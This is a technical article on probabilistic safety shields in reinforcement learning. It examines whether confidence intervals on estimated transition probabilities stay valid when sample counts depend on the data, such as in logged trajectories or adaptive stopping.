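# Are transition confidence intervals still valid when a shielded agent collects its own data?

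## Shields, estimated transition probabilities and what a confidence interval promises

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. When a mistake could crash a vehicle or injure someone, engineers can place a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield allows only actions that are safe enough according to a model of the environment.

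When the model's transition probabilities are correct, the shield's guarantee follows by calculation. In most applications they are unknown and have to be estimated from observed transitions, usually as confidence intervals, so the guarantee depends on the intervals being valid. The textbook formulas for these intervals assume that the number of observations is fixed in advance. A shielded agent easily breaks that assumption, because its own choices determine how often it tries each action, and it may stop gathering data once the intervals look narrow enough.

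### The model and the shield

The model is nearly always a Markov decision process (MDP). It has finite sets of states and actions, and each state-action pair has its own probability distribution over next states. That distribution is the same on every visit, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and together with the MDP it determines the probability of every possible course of events. A safety specification classifies each course as acceptable or unacceptable. The simplest kind lists unsafe states that the agent must avoid for the next h steps.

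For example, a warehouse robot at a junction can take either a detour or a ramp to the loading dock. The detour takes longer but always gets the robot there. On the ramp, the robot slides off the edge with probability p, which counts as an unsafe state, and otherwise reaches the dock.

Early shields blocked every action that could ever lead to an unsafe state. On that rule the robot may never use the ramp, however small p is. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more tolerant kind. For each action they compute the smallest achievable probability of a violation, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and they block the action if this figure is too large a multiple of the figure for the safest action in that state. More recent shields often use an absolute limit instead. Let Q(s, a) be the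 greatest achievable probability of keeping to the specification after taking action a in state s. The shield allows a in s when

Q(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ,

where θ is the violation threshold, the largest risk that the shield tolerates. For the robot, Q(junction, ramp) = 1 − p, so the shield opens the ramp exactly when p ≤ θ.

Some states may have no action that meets the threshold θ. In those states, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action whose safety is within a small margin of the safest one. The agent therefore always has an action available, but θ no longer bounds the safety of the allowed actions in those states.

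Even without estimation error, the shield can let the total risk exceed its threshold, because it applies the threshold afresh at every decision and ignores risks the agent has already run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can take an action with an immediate 10% chance of failure or one that adds no risk. In the third, a 10% chance of failure is unavoidable. With a threshold of θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action in the first state, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and allows it in the second by the same calculation. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

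*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) closes this gap when the transition probabilities are known. It gives each state a limit on the risk the agent may still take. Each choice must then set limits for the possible next states whose average, weighted by transition probability, does not exceed the current limit. This keeps the total probability of a violation below the threshold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to unknown probabilities. Estimated probabilities enter both kinds of shield at the same point, so the simpler per-decision shield is enough to explain their effect.

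### Assuming the worst inside the intervals

Suppose p is unknown, but trial runs have narrowed it down to a range. An interval MDP represents this knowledge by giving an interval for each transition probability instead of a single value. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action carries a risk between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. Optimism helps an agent explore, but only the robust shield provides a safety guarantee.

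With many states and steps, the worst case takes some computing. The calculation works backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the worst-case probability of staying safe for k more steps from state s. It is 0 for every unsafe state, and V₀(s) = 1 for every safe one. For the other cases,

Qₖ(s, a) = min over T′ of Σ T′(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Vₖ(s) = max over a of Qₖ(s, a).

The minimum runs over every distribution T′ whose probabilities all lie inside their intervals. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast way to find it. The method first gives each successor the lower end of its interval. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor and filling each one to its upper end until nothing remains.

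Let the ramp have a third outcome, a skid, from which the robot still ends in an unsafe state with worst-case probability 0.2.

| Successor | Interval | Risk from there on | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.02 to 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Skid | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Dock | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |

The lower ends add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.08 of this goes to the fall, raising its probability to its upper end of 0.10. The remaining 0.15 goes to the skid, raising its probability to 0.20, which is still below its upper end. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.14, so a shield with θ = 0.15 allows the ramp. If we had used both upper ends without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, the risk would have been 0.16 and the shield would have blocked the ramp.

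Such a shield is sound if every interval contains the true probability. The true distribution is then one of the candidates T′, and a minimum over candidates cannot exceed the value at any one of them. So if Vₖ₋₁ is nowhere larger than the true probability of staying safe for k − 1 steps, Qₖ and Vₖ are nowhere larger than the true probabilities for k steps. The two are equal at k = 0, so by induction the bound holds for any horizon. An action that passes the test on the interval MDP therefore passes it on the true MDP. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for a specification without a time limit, under which the agent must reach a target before it meets an unsafe state.

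That argument assumes only that the intervals contain the true transition probabilities. If they do, it doesn't matter who collected the data or how. If an interval misses the true value, the shield may still be safe, for instance because the interval for p lies wholly above the true value, but the argument no longer proves that it is. Data collection therefore matters only because it can affect the probability that the intervals contain the true values.

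### Two ways to compute an interval

If the robot goes up the ramp n times and k of those runs end in a fall, the observed frequency is p̂ = k/n. A confidence interval is a rule that turns n and k into a range, and its coverage is the probability that the range contains the true fall probability p. Coverage describes the rule rather than any single range, because p is fixed while k, and therefore the range, can vary from one set of runs to the next. If the coverage is at least 1 − δ for every value of p, then δ is the error budget, the allowed probability that the range misses p.

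Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the interval

p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

cut off at 0 and 1. Its width depends on n and δ alone, so it is as wide for a rare event as for a coin toss.

The Clopper–Pearson interval works from the binomial distribution, the exact law of k. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer falls would have a probability of only δ/2. Its lower end is the value at which k or more falls would have that same small probability. In terms of quantiles of the beta distribution,

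lower end = Beta⁻¹(δ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k),

with the lower end set to 0 when k = 0 and the upper end set to 1 when k = n.

With 5 falls in 100 runs and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's radius is √(ln 20 / 200) ≈ 0.122, so its interval runs from 0 to 0.172. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.020 to 0.102. A shield with θ = 0.15 would therefore block the ramp using Hoeffding's interval but allow it using Clopper–Pearson. The gap is large here because falls are rare, and the chance of disaster is usually small for any action worth considering. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared the number of samples each method needs in its worst case, a frequency of one half, and Clopper–Pearson needed fewer than Hoeffding there too. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026)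 uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments for the same reason. Hoeffding's formula is still used mainly because it is easy to write down and reason with.

Narrower intervals exist, but some of them sacrifice coverage. The plain Wilson interval reaches 1 − δ coverage only on average over different values of p. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects it because its coverage can fall below 1 − δ in small samples, especially when p is near 0 or 1, and a shield needs a guarantee at the particular p it faces. Using Clopper–Pearson instead makes the shield more conservative, because this method, although statisticians call it "exact", often covers p with a probability well above 1 − δ.

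### From one interval to the whole model

The soundness argument needs every interval in the model to be correct at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So if there are m uncertain transitions and each interval misses the true value with probability at most δ/m, the interval MDP contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ.

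Dividing the error budget among many transitions widens each interval only moderately, because the width depends on the logarithm of δ. Suppose the ramp is one of 1,000 uncertain transitions in a larger warehouse and the total budget is still 0.1, so each interval gets 0.0001. After 5 falls in 100 runs, Hoeffding's upper end rises from 0.172 to 0.27 and Clopper–Pearson's from 0.102 to about 0.19. Both now exceed θ = 0.15, so both shields close the ramp. The robot needs about 330 runs per state-action pair, instead of 100, to restore Hoeffding's old radius.

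Meggendorfer and colleagues show that some of this budget is wasted. A pair with one possible successor needs no interval, since the probability is 1. A pair with two needs only one interval, because the second probability is 1 minus the first, so the two estimates are right or wrong together. They also point out that the union bound is slightly looser than necessary when the estimates for different pairs are independent. In that case, each of 1,000 pairs could have a budget of 1 − 0.9^(1/1000), or about 0.000105. This saves almost nothing and requires an independence assumption that the union bound doesn't need.

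### The error budget and the violation threshold

Every guarantee of this kind contains two probabilities. The error budget δ is the chance that unrepresentative data produce intervals that miss the true transition probabilities. The violation threshold θ is the risk of violating the specification that the shield allows even when the intervals are correct. Galesloot and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows leaves the agent able to satisfy the specification with probability at least 1 − θ.

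The error probability δ applies once, when the data are collected, because those data determine whether the intervals contain the true transition probabilities. If they do not, the shield has no guarantee in any later episode. The risk θ applies to each new attempt. More data narrow the intervals, which lets the shield allow more actions, but they change neither δ nor θ, which the designer sets beforehand.

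A strict threshold can also make a guarantee look stricter than it is. Galesloot and colleagues set δ = 0.1 in all four of their benchmarks, with θ = 0.2 in three and θ = 0.01 in the fourth, a version of Pac-Man. For a shield that bounds the total risk of an episode, the guarantee with the Pac-Man values would allow a violation in the first episode with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly all of which comes from δ.

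The notation in the literature makes the two easy to confuse. Jansen and colleagues use δ for the strictness of their shield, which is unrelated to confidence. A higher δ blocks more actions.

### Knowing which successors are possible

So far we have assumed that the possible outcomes (fall, skid and dock) are known. We cannot learn this list from data alone. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain why with the example of a coin that is tossed forever. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none, but we cannot distinguish these cases from a finite run of tails, however long.

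A shield has the same problem. Suppose the robot has used the ramp 100 times without a fall, and nobody knows whether a fall is possible. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a fall is about 0.03 at δ = 0.1. A worst-case calculation must assume that probability on every trip, which gives a 95% risk of a fall over 100 further trips. With no limit on the number of trips, a fall becomes certain in the worst case, even though it may be impossible.

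The two standard solutions each make an assumption about the world. One, called the grey-box setting, assumes that the set of possible successors is known and only their probabilities are unknown. For example, a warehouse plan may show that one corridor has no edge to fall from. Impossible transitions get probability exactly 0, and possible ones get an interval whose lower end stays above 0, so every MDP inside the intervals has the same graph. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. both make this assumption.

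The other is to assume that every nonzero probability is at least p_min, as is usual in the black-box setting. In the interval version of their shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test for unseen successors by adding up the lower ends of the intervals for all successors seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, there can be no further successor unless one of the intervals is wrong, and the error budget already covers that case. If all 100 runs ended at the dock, the lower end for the dock is 0.970, which is enough to rule out other outcomes when p_min = 0.05, since 0.970 exceeds 0.95. With p_min = 0.01, it takes 299 such runs. The test depends on a correct p_min, which has to come from knowledge of the system.

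### Two promises

Both interval formulas accept any n, so someone could compute an interval for the ramp after every run and watch it shrink. Iₙ is the interval after n runs. A method might give two different guarantees about this series.

| | Fixed-sample interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| In words | For each n, coverage has probability at least 1 − δ | With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage holds for all n |
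| In symbols | For all n: P(p ∈ Iₙ) ≥ 1 − δ | P(for all n: p ∈ Iₙ) ≥ 1 − δ |

Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson limit the chance of a miss to δ after 50 runs, and likewise after 100 runs, but the chance of a miss at one or the other is not limited to δ. Methods known as confidence sequences use different formulas to limit the chance of a miss anywhere in the whole series to δ. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* credits Clopper–Pearson with coverage "for every sample size", which is correct for each sample size taken separately, though a quick reader could easily take it to mean all sample sizes at once.

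The guarantee in the left-hand column is enough for the soundness argument if someone decides on 100 runs in advance, makes them and computes one interval. Other procedures use many values of n or choose n based on the data. For example, an agent may stop when its bounds look tight, or its shield may change every thousand episodes. Everything that follows depends on the difference between the two columns.

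## A shield built once from a fixed number of simulator samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their robust shield from a single set of samples whose size they choose in advance. They place a simulator of the environment in each state, try each action there a set number of times and count the outcomes. From the counts they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition, and they derive the shield from a worst-case calculation over those intervals. The agent begins to learn only after the shield is built, and the shield restricts its actions from the first step.

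Kueffner and colleagues classify sampling any state-action pair at will as the strongest form of access to an unknown MDP. A simulator makes this practical because it can send the robot up the ramp 20,000 times without damage. The guarantee then depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the real ramp is more slippery than the simulated one, the intervals are valid for the simulator's transition probabilities but may not contain the real ones.

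### Checking the interval proof

Let K be the number of falls in n simulated trips up the ramp. The Clopper–Pearson proof rests on one fact, that K has the binomial distribution with parameters n and p. The whole interval lies below p only when K is so small that a count that low or lower had a probability under δ/2. If k* is the largest such count, then

P(upper end < p) = P(K ≤ k*) < δ/2.

The same argument bounds the chance that the interval lies entirely above p, so the total chance of a miss is below δ. For example, with n = 100, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the interval misses p if there are at most 4 falls or at least 16. These outcomes have probabilities 0.024 and 0.040, so the interval misses with probability 0.064.

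K is binomial only if the number of trips, n, does not depend on their outcomes and each trip has the same chance of a fall, whatever happened on the others. The first condition holds in this protocol because the experimenters fix n for every state-action pair before the first draw. No policy chooses which pair to sample next, so a run of falls cannot lead to fewer samples from the ramp. The second condition holds because each state-action pair has one fixed distribution over next states, and the simulator draws from it independently each time.

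The proof also covers only one interval, computed at one n. The agent generates many more transitions in the simulator while it learns, but these are never added to the counts. The intervals and the shield therefore don't change, so there is no later interval that could miss the true transition probability.

### From the intervals to the soundness theorem

If each of the ψ transition intervals has an error probability of at most τ, the union bound implies that all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − ψτ. Setting τ = 0.05/ψ gives an overall confidence of at least 0.95.

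The size of ψ depends on what the designer knows. One of the test environments is a grid of 225 cells with five actions. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, every cell might follow every other, and ψ = 225² × 5 = 253,125. In fact, each action leads to at most five cells, apart from resets after the agent reaches a goal, so a designer who knows this can reduce ψ to about 5,600. Not knowing the possible transitions makes ψ 45 times larger, which widens the intervals by about 14% under Hoeffding's formula.

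The soundness theorem states that if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, then every policy that obeys the shield violates the specification with probability at most θ in the true MDP. This condition holds with probability at least 1 − ψτ, so the bound of θ does too.

The proof uses the risk limits described earlier, which start at θ. Because the probabilities are unknown, the worst-case average of the next limits must not exceed the current limit. A state's limit must be at least the smallest worst-case risk achievable from that state, so the agent always has a permitted choice. Once the agent has violated the specification, the limit must be 1.

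If the intervals are correct, the expected next limit under the true probabilities is therefore never above the current limit, so the limit is a supermartingale. Its expected value at the first violation or at step m, whichever comes first, is still at most θ. Since the limit equals 1 at a violation and is never negative, the probability of a violation within m steps is at most θ. This holds for every m, so it holds for the whole episode.

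In the three-state example from Heck and colleagues, the risk limit θ is 0.2. The risky action in the first state uses 0.1 of it, which leaves 0.1 to spread over the 90% of runs that continue, so each of those runs has a limit of about 0.111. A second risky action would use 0.1 of that and leave a limit of about 0.012 for the last state, which has an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The shield therefore blocks the second risky action, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 instead of 0.271.

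Because the theorem covers every policy that obeys the shield, the agent can change its behaviour as it learns without using any more of the error budget.

### What too few samples do to the shield

Now suppose the designer does not know the three 10% risks in this example and estimates each from n simulator runs, exactly 10% of which fail. For an overall confidence of 0.95, each of the three intervals can have an error probability of at most 0.05/3.

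| Runs per action | Upper end of each interval | Shield with θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | None exists |
| 100 | 0.19 | Blocks both risky actions |
| 20,000 | 0.105 | Allows one risky action |

After 10 runs, the unavoidable risk in the last state could be as high as 0.52, so no choice of actions provably stays within the limit of 0.2. After 100 runs a shield exists, but the last state might account for nearly all of the allowed risk. It takes more than 10,000 runs for the shield to allow as much as it would if the probabilities were known.

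Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound how much reward their shield can cost. Suppose future rewards have discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. As a share of the full range of possible returns, the loss is at most

ε + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ)

for any number of steps T. Here ε is zero if the worst-case calculation is exact. The largest gap between a true next-state distribution and any distribution the intervals permit is η, and Δ is the largest resulting error in the minimum risk of a state. The margin κ is the amount by which some policy beats the safety threshold even in the worst case. The theorem puts a condition on merged states, which holds automatically if the shield distinguishes every state.

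The bound shows that the loss can disappear as the data grow, but it is far too loose to predict the loss in practice. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and both ε and Δ set to zero, guaranteeing a loss below a tenth requires η to be about 0.00002, which takes on the order of a billion samples per pair. The experiments give a better idea of the loss at realistic sample sizes.

### The experiments

The experiments used two variants of each of three environments. In media streaming, the agent chooses between a slow and a fast setting to keep a buffer from running empty. In the gridworld, it looks for coloured goals among bombs, and one move in ten goes in an unintended direction. In Pac-Man, it collects coins while a ghost chases it.

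| Environment | What counts as a violation | θ | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast setting more than 50 times | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | A randomly moving danger level rises above 20 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Gridworld | Entering a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Gridworld, timed rule | Not reaching a medic within 10 steps of a bomb and staying one more step | 0.01 | 4,950 |
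| Pac-Man | Meeting the ghost | 0.05 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Meeting the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The overall confidence was 0.95, and the sample size ranged from 10 to 20,000 per state-action pair. The gridworld has 1,125 pairs, so the largest size requires 22.5 million simulator draws before learning starts. One interval shield was given the transition graph, and another had to infer it from a minimum transition probability. Both were compared with a shield computed from the true probabilities and one computed from point estimates. Each result is an average over three random seeds, with 15 evaluation episodes to measure how often the agent kept to the specification.

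Wherever the interval shields could be built, they met the required safety level. With few samples, they were much safer than required, which reduced the reward. As the number of samples increased, the reward approached that of the shield that used the true probabilities. In slippery Pac-Man, the smallest sample sizes gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the specification.

The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The first version of media streaming provides little evidence about the value of intervals, though, because its violations depend only on how often the agent chooses the fast setting. A wrong estimate of the buffer's behaviour therefore cannot make the shield unsafe.

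### Why point estimates fail

The point-estimate shield takes the observed frequency k/n as the true probability and applies the 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which assumes a known MDP. Galesloot and colleagues note that a model built from point estimates leaves out their uncertainty. The shield therefore treats an action that looks safe after 10 trials the same as one that looks equally safe after 10,000.

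Suppose the ramp's true risk is 0.2 and θ = 0.15. A shield that compares the observed frequency with θ opens the ramp after 10 runs if it has seen at most one fall, which has probability 0.38. After 100 runs, the probability of opening it is still 0.13. An interval shield with δ = 0.1 opens the ramp only if the upper end of its interval falls below the true risk, which has probability under 0.05 at any sample size fixed in advance.

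The problem grows with the number of actions. If a model has 20 such actions and the shield samples each 100 times, the chance that it wrongly allows at least one is about 94%. An agent trained for reward will tend to find any wrongly allowed actions when the dangerous route also earns more reward, as a shortcut often does.

Rare outcomes are especially easy to miss. In the gridworld, a move slips in any particular wrong direction with probability 0.025. Ten samples of the move contain no such slip 78% of the time, and the point estimate is then zero. If there is a bomb in that direction, the shield is computed as if the move could not reach it.

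### How much 15 episodes can show

The evaluation episodes measure how often the agent violates the specification, but 15 episodes is a small sample even for that. Pac-Man allows a 5% risk, and a policy with twice that risk completes 15 episodes without a violation 21% of the time. A policy with exactly 5% risk has at least one violation 54% of the time, and a single violation in 15 episodes puts the measured safety below 95%. Pooling the three seeds gives 45 episodes. Even with no violations among them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk would be 6.4%, which is above the 5% allowed in Pac-Man and far above the 1% allowed in the timed gridworld. The episodes are more informative where θ = 0.5, because violations would soon reveal a shield that badly exceeded that limit.

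These results show even less about coverage. All the episodes run under one shield depend on the same set of simulator samples, so running more episodes cannot show how often other sets would give an interval that misses the true transition probability. Three seeds give at most three independent sets for each environment and sample size. Even if someone checked all three sets and found no misses, the 95% lower confidence bound on coverage would be only 37%. Safe episodes are weaker evidence than such a check, because a shield can be safe even when some of its intervals are wrong.

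The experimenters know the true probabilities in these environments, so they could test coverage directly with little compute. Without training any agent, they could draw many sets of samples, compute the intervals for each set, and count the sets in which at least one interval excludes the true probability. Showing at 95% confidence that coverage is at least 0.95 would take 59 sets without a miss. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for coverage here is the proof, and the experiments mainly show how much reward the agent loses by being cautious.

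### Adding samples until a shield exists

A designer who can't build a shield from 10 samples per pair will naturally collect more and try again. If they repeat this until they can build one, the final n depends on the outcomes. K is then no longer binomial, because sampling tends to stop when there happen to have been few failures.

Retrying until a shield can be built breaks the confidence guarantee, even if each attempt uses fresh data. Suppose the last state in the three-state example has a true unavoidable risk of 0.25, so that no valid shield exists for θ = 0.2. A designer draws 100 new samples, tries to build a shield, discards the data if the attempt fails, and starts again. An attempt succeeds only if the upper end of its interval is below 0.2. This is unlikely on any one attempt, but certain to happen eventually if attempts are unlimited. The resulting shield is always invalid,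 even though the interval in each attempt had the promised coverage. Kueffner and colleagues identify the same error in many published methods that sample until the result is precise enough.

The same caution applies to the shield that infers the transition graph, which needs a minimum number of samples before it can rule out unseen successors. If the designer finds that number by sampling until the test passes, n depends on the data, which violates the protocol. The designer can instead calculate n from prior knowledge, or estimate it in a trial run and discard those data. The final intervals must then come from a single new set of n samples per pair, and the designer has to accept the result even if that set gives no shield.

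## A shield built from logged trajectories, where visit counts are random

Many systems have no simulator, but their operators keep a log of past behaviour. Galesloot and colleagues build a shield from such a log of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that an earlier policy, called the baseline policy, produced in the real environment. The designer can no longer decide to try the ramp exactly 100 times. The baseline policy determined how many ramp trips are in the log, and that number can depend on how the trips turned out.

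### From the log to the shield

For each state-action pair, the method counts the visits N(s, a) and how often each next state followed. It then applies Hoeffding's formula, replacing the planned sample size with N(s, a) and the error budget δ with δ_T, which is δ divided by the number of transitions in the model. The designer supplies the transition graph and the unsafe and target states. As before, a worst-case calculation on the interval MDP then gives the shield.

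The shield restricts an offline learner that uses the same log. The learner uses safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which changes the baseline policy only where there is enough data. For a state-action pair with at most three visits (seven in one benchmark), it copies the baseline's probabilities. The baseline may take dangerous actions there, so Galesloot and colleagues shield it first, removing the blocked actions and sharing their probability equally among the allowed ones.

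The safety guarantee depends on a corollary about coverage, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every true transition probability lies in its interval. The argument is the same as for simulator samples, with Hoeffding's inequality in place of Clopper–Pearson. The theorem about the shield describes this probability as conditional on the dataset. But 1 − δ can only describe coverage across the datasets that the baseline policy might have produced, not coverage for a single dataset, and the visit counts differ from one dataset to the next.

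The implementation has a second gap, unrelated to the counts. It centres each interval on the mode of a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to adding imaginary observations of every successor. But Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance from p to the observed frequency, which can be far from the mode in small samples. Suppose a pair has four successors and the prior adds four imaginary observations of each. After 5 falls in 10 trips, the observed frequency of falling is 0.5, but the interval is centred on 9/26 ≈ 0.35. Centring the interval on the observed frequency removes the problem.

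### What the experiments measured

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, with a new log each time. The benchmarks were randomly generated MDPs with traps, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. The baseline policies mixed a sensible heuristic with random actions, and they collected the logs without a shield.

With small logs, the shielded learners generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones, and the gap narrowed as the logs grew. The advantage was larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the average over the worst ten of the 1,000 shielded runs was higher than the average over all the unshielded runs at every log size. On the frozen lake with small logs, the shielded learner's policy avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, while the unshielded learner missed the goal and also took unsafe actions.

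The gains on small logs are weak evidence for the guarantee, because the intervals there are so wide that they carry almost no information. The random MDPs have up to 800 transitions, so with δ = 0.1 each interval is allowed an error probability of about 0.000125. Hoeffding's radius then stays above 1 until the fifth visit and above 0.49 until the twentieth. With intervals this wide, many states probably have no action that meets the threshold, and in those states the shield falls back on the safest actions available. The theorem does not cover this fallback, though it may well be useful.

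The experiments also measured safety only indirectly, through reward. Unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with negative performance must sometimes reach one, but a policy can also reach them and still have positive performance if it collects enough reward elsewhere. Galesloot and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the true probabilities, although 1,000 logs would be enough to estimate a 10% miss rate to within about two percentage points.

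### Where the fixed-sample proof breaks

Let N be the random visit count for the ramp and Iₙ the interval after n trips. The probability that the final interval misses the true fall probability p is

P(p ∉ I_N) = Σₙ P(N = n) · P(p ∉ Iₙ | N = n).

Hoeffding's inequality bounds P(p ∉ Iₙ), the probability that the interval misses p after a fixed number n of trips. The sum instead contains the probability of a miss given that the log has exactly n trips, and such logs can be unrepresentative.

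Suppose p = 0.5, δ = 0.1, and the operator uses Clopper–Pearson intervals. After exactly 5 trips, the interval misses p only if all 5 end the same way, which has probability 0.0625. After exactly 8, it misses p only if at least 7 end the same way, which has probability 0.070. Suppose instead that the operator sends the robot up the ramp 5 times, moves on to another route if all 5 trips end the same way, and otherwise adds 3 more. The chance of a miss is then 0.0625 + 0.0391 = 0.1016, just above δ. If the operator adds another 3 trips unless at least 7 of the 8 ended the same way, the chance of a miss rises to 0.126.

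Researchers often treat observed counts as if they were planned. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, also estimate interval MDPs from trajectories, and they cite the Markov property to justify treating each recorded transition as an independent trial. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe their interval methods as "agnostic of the sampling method" and list fixed datasets as a possible source. The Markov property does make each new outcome independent of the past, given that the visit takes place. But earlier outcomes can affect whether there is another visit, and therefore the final count.

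### A list written in advance

We can see how much of the independence remains by imagining a long list of next states for each state-action pair, drawn independently from the pair's true distribution before the agent starts. On the first visit to the pair, the agent reads the first entry and moves to that state. On the second visit, it reads the second entry, and so on. This produces trajectories with exactly the same probabilities as drawing each next state during the visit.

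The agent's policy can use the entries it has already read, but it can affect only how many entries it reads from each list, not their values. So for any n fixed in advance, the first n entries of a list are an ordinary independent sample, and an interval computed from them has its usual coverage. Policy-dependent sampling can harm coverage only through the number of entries read.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a formal version. Let T(s′) be the probability that the pair leads to s′. For any fixed sequence of next states s₁, …, sₘ,

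P(the first m visits occur and lead to s₁, …, sₘ) ≤ T(s₁) · T(s₂) · … · T(sₘ).

To see why, take the visits one at a time. The probability that visit i occurs and leads to sᵢ, given the earlier outcomes, is the probability that it occurs multiplied by T(sᵢ). The first factor is at most 1, so dropping it can only increase the product. Adding up over all the sequences that would give a bad interval, we get

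P(at least n visits occur and Iₙ misses p) ≤ δ

for every fixed n.

The probability of making n visits and getting a bad estimate can be much smaller than the probability of a bad estimate given n visits. In Strehl and Littman's example, state 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to state 1 or on to state 3 with probability 1/2 each, and state 3 has no exit. An agent that visits state 2 ten times must have returned to state 1 at least nine times, so the observed frequency of returning is 0.9 or 1, although the true probability is 0.5. Given ten visits, the estimate is certain to be bad. But ten visits occur with probability only 1/512, so ten visits and a bad estimate are very unlikely together. A designer who finds ten visits in a log can't claim 90% confidence for ten-visit logs in particular.

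### Observed frequencies become biased

When the outcomes affect the visit count, the observed frequency is biased. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 1/2, and the agent tries it once more only if the first try succeeds. Half the time the observed success frequency is 0, a quarter of the time it is 1/2, and a quarter of the time it is 1, so it averages 0.375.

The size of the bias follows from one identity. Each visit adds p to the expected number of successes K, so E[K] = p · E[N]. Writing p̂ = K/N and assuming at least one visit, we have

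E[p̂] − p = −Cov(N, p̂) / E[N].

In the example, the expected number of tries is 1.5 and the covariance is 0.1875, so the bias is −0.125. The observed frequency is too low on average when high frequencies tend to come with many visits, and too high when they tend to come with few.

The direction of the bias matters for a shield. If a fall ends the visits, the logged frequency of falls is biased upward, and the shield becomes more cautious. If the robot tries again after a skid but leaves once it reaches the dock, the logged frequency of skids is biased downward. With a skid probability of 1/2 and at most two tries, the average observed frequency of skids is 0.375.

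Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the bias in logged trajectories. In their example, the agent stays in a state with some probability at each step and otherwise leaves for good. With a single trajectory, the bias can reach 0.22. The same example could describe a robot that uses the ramp until it falls. If the true risk of falling on each use is 0.3, the expected observed frequency of falls is 0.3 · ln(1/0.3) / 0.7 ≈ 0.52.

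The bias shrinks quickly as the number of independent episodes in the log grows. In the same example, it is roughly p(1 − p)/M for M episodes. With 100 episodes, that is about 0.002, while the ordinary random error is about 0.025. In a log of many short episodes under an unchanging baseline policy, such as most of those Galesloot and colleagues use, N also varies little relative to its size. Hoeffding's intervals are also wide, so they probably contain the true values at about the rate given in the corollary. A proof that they do so for every log size and every MDP is missing.

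### When a random count does no harm

If N is independent of the entries on the pair's list, the original proof works. Among the logs with N = n, the n outcomes are still an independent sample, so each conditional miss probability in the sum is at most δ, and so is their average.

For example, suppose the log contains a fixed number of episodes, the baseline policy does not learn, and the robot can reach the ramp only once per episode. Whether it takes the ramp in an episode depends on events before the trip, and the outcome can affect only the rest of that episode. The same is true of any state-action pair if the state includes the step number, because no state can then recur within an episode.

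When an agent visits a state repeatedly, the visit count usually depends on which next states it observed. Karabag and Topcu note that bias generally arises when the possible next states differ in how likely the agent is to return from them, as they nearly always do in safety problems. In Galesloot and colleagues' benchmarks, for example, an agent that enters a trap or a hole stays there, and a boat that goes over the waterfall starts again at the far end of the river.

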